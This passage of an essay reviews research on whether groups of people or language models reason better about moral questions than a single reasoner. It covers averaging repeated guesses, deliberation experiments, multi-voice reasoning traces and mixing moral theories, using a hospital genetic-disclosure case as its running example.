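The first part needs more answers than people might expect. If one reasoner would suggest the approved letter in 10 per cent of attempts, there is a 73 per cent chance that it will be missing from all three first answers, and it will then look like the product of discussion. With thirty answers, that chance falls to 4 per cent. A researcher can easily collect thirty answers from language models, but with people would have to ask others from the same population.

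Questioning members separately tests whether they accept the conclusion or are just going along with the group. Members should also explain how the conclusion meets their original objection, since a model in particular may repeat an answer because it has just read it. The third part compares the group with a single reasoner, to separate the benefit of several outlooks from the benefit of thinking for longer. The single reasoner must have every fact that came up in the discussion.

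A few of Moshman and Geil's groups may have solved the selection task even though no member had the answer at first, but the answer to that puzzle can be proved.

Li and colleagues' hidden profiles offer stronger evidence on this point. Before discussion, copies of GPT-4.1 were so rarely right that at most about 3 per cent of groups of four can have included a member with the right answer. The score after discussion was 23 per cent, so most of the successes must have come from groups in which nobody was right at first. However, these groups fail the third part, because a single copy with all the facts did much better.

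Navajas and colleagues' study in Buenos Aires meets the second part, because people's private ratings changed after their groups had agreed. But a rating between the members' first ratings is not a new conclusion. The *DeliberationBench* experiment could not meet the first part, because each of its procedures returned one of the original drafts.

The Habermas Machine does best on the second part, because people rated the statements individually. It probably meets a weak version of the first, because no member had written the final statement, but new wording is not necessarily a new idea. The comparison with human mediators doesn't address the third part. To test that, researchers could have the same language model write a statement with equal computation but without the members' opinions, and see whether the group likes it just as much.

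Chaki and colleagues claim something close to the first part. Their comparison with each model's own allocation does not rule out averaging or show what one model could have done with three more rounds of thinking. Diamond's examples and Giovannelli and Kent's experiments were not designed to test any of the three parts. None of these studies establishes all three parts for a moral question.

Even an answer that passed the whole test could be wrong, because a group can invent a bad idea together and sincerely believe it afterwards. The researcher would still need to check it for false beliefs, overlooked people and inconsistencies. In the inherited-disease case, the approved letter would probably fail the first step of the test, since an experienced genetic counsellor would likely suggest it before the discussion began.

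## One reasoner taking several perspectives

An experienced genetic counsellor could probably come up with the approved letter on her own, because she has met enough families to imagine what both the brother and his sister would say. If one person can consider a question from several sides, a committee may be more work for the same result. The same is true of language models, since one model can set out the case for several outlooks in a single answer.

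### Asking the same person twice

A person can improve an estimate slightly by guessing twice and averaging the guesses. In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people eight factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then unexpectedly asked everyone to guess again, half of them immediately and half three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess. Vul and Pashler estimated that an immediate second guess helped about a tenth as much as another person's guess would, and that a second guess three weeks later helped about a third as much.

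Part of a person's error stays the same each time she answers, perhaps because she has a false belief about American airports. The rest varies by chance, and averaging her own guesses reduces only this random part. In the invented example below, each part contributes half of her average squared error of 100, and other people are as accurate as she is, with errors unrelated to hers.

| Guesses averaged | Average squared error |
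|---|---|
| One guess | 100 |
| Two from the same person | 75 |
| An unlimited number from the same person | 50 |
| One each from two people | 50 |
| One each from ten people | 10 |

A person who averages her own guesses can't do better than if she had averaged one guess with one other person's, no matter how many guesses she makes. Waiting three weeks between guesses probably helps because she has forgotten her first answer and is less likely to repeat it.

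In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig (2009) asked people to estimate the dates of historical events twice. Before the second estimate, they told some people to assume the first was wrong, think of reasons why, and consider whether those reasons made it too early or too late. Averaging the two estimates reduced this group's error by about 4 per cent, but barely helped people who had simply estimated again. The group's improvement was about half what they would have gained by averaging their first estimate with another person's.

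A committee member who would tell the mother with cancer everything could use the same method, by assuming her own answer is wrong and looking for what she has missed. She might remember that nobody has asked about the mother's earlier illnesses. But if she gives honesty too much weight, she will probably do so on both attempts, and averaging her two answers won't correct that. Neither study used moral questions, so we don't know how much of the error in people's moral judgments repeats across attempts.

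### Deliberation within

The political philosopher Robert Goodin calls reasoning of this kind "deliberation within". Millions of citizens can't all talk to one another, so in 2000 he proposed that they do more of their deliberating in their own heads. He thinks conversation is valuable mainly because it prompts people to weigh reasons, which they can also do alone if they make others "imaginatively present". One advantage is that a person can imagine people who could never come to a meeting, such as future generations.

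Hugo Mercier and Hélène Landemore reply that someone challenged by a real opponent has to answer the challenge or revise her view, and either may bring up considerations she would not have thought of alone. If she only imagines an opponent, she can raise only the objections she already knows or can work out.

Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues, in *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*, compared the two kinds of deliberation in a field experiment on immigration reform. In 2017 they recruited constituents of two US senators, Mike Crapo of Idaho and Thom Tillis of North Carolina, and assigned them at random to one of three conditions:

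- In public deliberation, people joined a moderated online text chat in groups of two to nine. They discussed the pros and cons of a path to citizenship, tighter border security and stricter regulation of employment.
- In individual deliberation, people watched the same videos and considered the same trade-offs alone, in a questionnaire designed to stop them from rushing.
- In the information-only condition, people had access to the same material but could skip it.

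The analysis covers 198 people from the first condition and 102 from each of the others. After the session, everyone answered 41 questions, which the researchers grouped into nine outcomes: attitudes to the session, perceived changes of mind, knowledge, enthusiasm, anxiety, anger, trust in government, and two measures of political efficacy. The efficacy measures are, roughly, whether people feel able to take part in politics and whether they think politicians respond.

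| Gain over information only (percentage points) | Individual | Public | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine outcomes together | 3.3 | 5.8 | 0.006 |
| Attitudes to the session | 4 | 10 | under 0.001 |
| Perceived changes of mind | 5 | 9 | 0.020 |
| Enthusiasm | 3 | 9 | 0.002 |
| Knowledge | 7 | 4 | 0.4 |

The other five outcomes showed no clear difference between public and individual deliberation. Public discussion was better mainly at making people feel enthusiastic about the issue and believe that the session was worthwhile and had changed their minds. These effects benefit a democracy, but people can feel that they have changed their minds without having reached a better view.

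The knowledge outcome, a six-question quiz on facts in the materials, was the only one with right and wrong answers. The people who had deliberated alone improved slightly more on it, though this could easily be chance. No outcome measured whether anybody's opinion about immigration policy was correct or well reasoned.

The chats in the public condition lasted 45 minutes to an hour, whereas people in the other two conditions spent 10 to 20 minutes on the whole survey, so some of the advantage of talking may come from spending longer on the subject. People in the public condition also had to turn up at a fixed time, which may have affected who took part. The researchers weighted the results to balance characteristics such as age, education and interest in politics, but this can't correct for differences they didn't measure. They accept that the costs of public deliberation may outweigh its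 benefits.

### Several voices in one model's working

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that reasoning models simulate a discussion between several perspectives in the traces they write before answering, and that this partly explains why they reason well. They collected traces from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, on 8,262 problems in fields such as science, mathematics and logic. They compared these with traces from two ordinary models, each built from the same base as one of the reasoning models.

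Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the traces and counted four conversational behaviours: asking a question and answering it, shifting to a different approach, disagreeing with an earlier point ("Wait, that can't be right"), and reconciling conflicting views. Its counts agreed fairly well with a human reader's. DeepSeek-R1's traces were 35 percentage points more likely than those of its ordinary counterpart to contain a question and answer, 21 points more likely to contain a shift, and 19 points more likely to contain a reconciliation. The differences were larger for QwQ-32B. All these comparisons adjust for the length of the traces.

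Gemini also divided the traces into voices. When DeepSeek-R1 rewrote a sentence about throwing hatred into a fire, Gemini found seven voices, including one that suggested new wordings and another that objected when a wording changed the meaning. Gemini could also identify the speakers in human debates fairly well after the researchers removed the speakers' names. But those debates did have several speakers, so this result doesn't show that a model's trace contains more than one reasoner.

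The evidence so far is correlational. DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers. This training might have made the model more accurate and its reasoning traces more conversational without either causing the other. The researchers attribute part of the accuracy advantage to conversational behaviour, but their statistical analysis can't rule out that training affected each separately.

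Two further experiments changed the behaviour directly. In the first, Kim and colleagues took a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output and found a pattern of internal activity that usually accompanies expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". They strengthened this pattern while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. One puzzle was to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and a correct answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, while pushing it in the opposite direction lowered accuracy to 23.8 per cent.

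This is good evidence that strengthening the pattern caused the improvement, but not that diverse perspectives did. All four conversational behaviours became more common, but the model also checked its results almost six more times per puzzle, which would help with arithmetic whether or not the trace resembled a conversation. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational pattern raised accuracy only about 4 points more than strengthening a random non-conversational one, so most of the gain seems specific to the pattern the researchers picked.

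In the second experiment, they trained small models on worked solutions to the same problems, written as either dialogues or monologues, all with correct answers. The models then practised the arithmetic puzzles and received rewards for right answers. After 40 training steps, a Qwen model trained on dialogues scored about 38 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for one trained on monologues. The corresponding Llama models scored 40 and 18 per cent after 150 steps. The format affected how quickly these models improved, though a Qwen model that had seen neither format eventually caught up with the one trained on dialogues.

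These results suggest that one model can get some of the benefits of argument in its own reasoning, but none of the 8,262 problems came from a moral benchmark. "Wait, that can't be right" is useful in a puzzle because the model can then redo the sum. It can't check in the same way whether honesty matters more than sparing the mother distress. And if the model has a false belief about what patients want, every perspective it takes is likely to share that belief.

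### One model playing every part

Giving each voice an explicit role doesn't guarantee a wider range of answers. In *When Models Choose the Question* (Hong and Yoon, 2026), one model played all the students in a philosophy class that had just read a chapter of *Nous*, a children's novel. Most of the students had instructions to show too much or too little of some Aristotelian quality, such as righteous indignation, and one had no such instructions. The students proposed questions, discussed and reworded them, chose one, and then chose a conclusion.

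Across 576 of these discussions, the share of questions that offered two explicit alternatives rose by 45 percentage points between the first proposals and the reworded versions. Offering two alternatives makes it harder to think of new answers. For example, a committee that asks "should we tell her or not?" will find it harder to think of asking the mother how much she wants to know.

The student without special instructions wrote 46 per cent of the chosen conclusions, compared with about 29 per cent expected by chance, but only 17 per cent of the chosen questions. The students with strong outlooks may therefore have been more useful for raising questions than for answering them. However, Hong and Yoon measured which contributions the group chose, not whether they were good. They also didn't test discussions between different models, so we can't tell whether the narrowing happened because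 one model played every part.

### Holding a model to one moral theory

*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) tested more directly whether mixing moral outlooks helps a single reasoner. Models worked through moral questions in four steps: identify the issue, consider intentions and context, look at the case from multiple perspectives, and reach a judgment. For each step, a second model divided 100 points among the five moral theories used in *MOREBENCH*, according to how much the step relied on each. The theory with the most points counted as dominant.

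The dominant theory changed between consecutive steps more than half the time, and only about one answer in six kept the same dominant theory throughout. These changes could be slight, though, because the dominant theory typically received only about 35 of the 100 points.

Answers that stuck to one theory matched the expected label 63.8 per cent of the time, compared with 61.8 per cent for those that switched at every step, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.48). GPT-5 showed a larger difference in the same direction, 6.7 points, which was also not significant (p = 0.08), and Llama did slightly better when it switched. Easy questions might also explain any advantage for sticking to one theory, if they produce both steady reasoning and right answers. The paper introduces these figures as results of a pilot with six OpenAI models, but its tables show that they come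 from the main study of GPT-5, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5.

To separate these possibilities, Huang and colleagues tested the six OpenAI models on 100 scenarios. They varied whether a model had to follow the four steps or could answer freely, and whether it could use any theory or was assigned one. When assigned a theory, the model answered each scenario five times, once under each theory, and the researchers averaged the five scores. The assigned theory was dominant in about 96 per cent of these answers.

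| Per cent matching the expected label | Free to mix theories | Held to one theory |
|---|---|---|
| Four steps | 60.8 | 53.4 |
| Free-form answer | 53.8 | 54.0 |

Letting the models mix theories raised the score by 7.4 points when they followed the steps, but made almost no difference when they did not. The paper reports a statistically significant gap of 7.7 points between these two effects, and the result held for five of the six models. But all six answered the same 100 scenarios, so an unusual selection could have affected them all in the same way.

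Huang and colleagues conclude that models reason best when they combine several moral perspectives in an organised way. This is the best evidence so far that one reasoner can gain from mixing outlooks, but it is hard to interpret because mixing was compared with the average score of five single theories. If those theories scored 62, 60, 55, 48 and 42 per cent with the four steps, their average would be 53.4 per cent, as in the experiment, but a model that always used the first theory would beat one that mixed them. The average may be low partly because models find some of the theories hard to apply. In a separate test, models told to reason as contractarians still switched theories in 43 per cent of the moves between steps.

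A vote among the five theories would have been a more informative comparison. The researchers already had an answer from each theory for every scenario, so they could have checked how often the most common answer matched the label. That would have compared one reasoner who considers five theories with the combined answer of five reasoners who each apply one. They report only the average, and they have not released the data others would need to count the votes.

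The labels also favour ordinary opinion. One of the study's three collections includes the case of someone who declines to be a bridesmaid at a friend's wedding, which is labelled neither good nor bad. A model that applies a strict theory of duty might call it bad and be marked wrong, even if it has applied the theory perfectly. A model that can use any theory can pick the considerations that lead to the usual verdict. The experiment therefore shows that mixing theories in an orderly way brought the models closer to the labels, but this may not make their moral judgments any sounder.

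### When to use separate reasoners

Separate reasoners have the clearest advantage when their errors are independent, because a single reasoner can average away only the part of its error that varies by chance. But different models often make the same mistakes, so a group of them may not have this advantage.

Involving several people also helps because they know different things. A doctor working alone could imagine the mother's point of view without learning that she had asked a nurse about her test results. Once the nurse has written this down, though, one reasoner can use it. In the hidden profile experiments, a single model with all the facts did far better than a group that had to pool them. The nurse should still be available, because a question from the person writing the recommendation may remind her of something she hadn't thought relevant.

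Sincere advocacy is harder to replace. In *On Liberty*, Mill says that people have to hear opposing arguments from "persons who actually believe them" and will defend them in earnest, not just from their own teachers. Someone who imagines an opponent can stop as soon as she has an answer she likes, but a real opponent may not accept it. The mother can also say with authority what she wants, which anyone speaking for her would have to guess.

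This argument works less well for groups of language models, because a copy told to argue for duty doesn't hold that view as a committed deontologist does. Making one member argue against the rest can also do harm, as it did to groups of Gemini 2.5 Flash in Li and colleagues' experiment. Models with different training may have more lasting differences in outlook.

A single reasoner sees the whole case at once, so it doesn't lose facts in passing them between members, as the groups in Wan and colleagues' experiment did. It also costs less, and it avoids the problem of a group whose majority votes accept every condition for a conclusion but reject the conclusion itself. Its reasons are more likely to fit together, which matters when a hospital has to explain a decision to a family.

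A model may also be harder to talk out of a verdict it reached by coherent reasoning. Huang and colleagues tried to change the verdicts of Llama and Qwen with three kinds of persuasion, such as appeals to expert authority. The models changed or modified their verdicts in 68 per cent of attempts when their earlier reasoning had kept to one theory, and in 88 per cent when it had switched between theories. The test used only 40 pieces of reasoning and counted three attempts on each as if they were independent, which overstates how certain the difference is. Resistance is also not always desirable, because some of the arguments might have been good. Even when their reasoning had kept to one theory, the models changed or modified their verdicts most of the time, so a single reasoner who has considered several perspectives may still need someone else to judge whether a new objection is sound.

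The hospital could combine the two approaches. The nurse and the social worker would write down what they know, and each committee member would privately record a verdict and the strongest reason for it. One person would then draft a recommendation from all these notes, and each member would check whether it answered their objection. A researcher could test whether the members' separate views helped by comparing this draft with one by somebody who had the same facts and the same amount of time, but not the verdicts or reasons.
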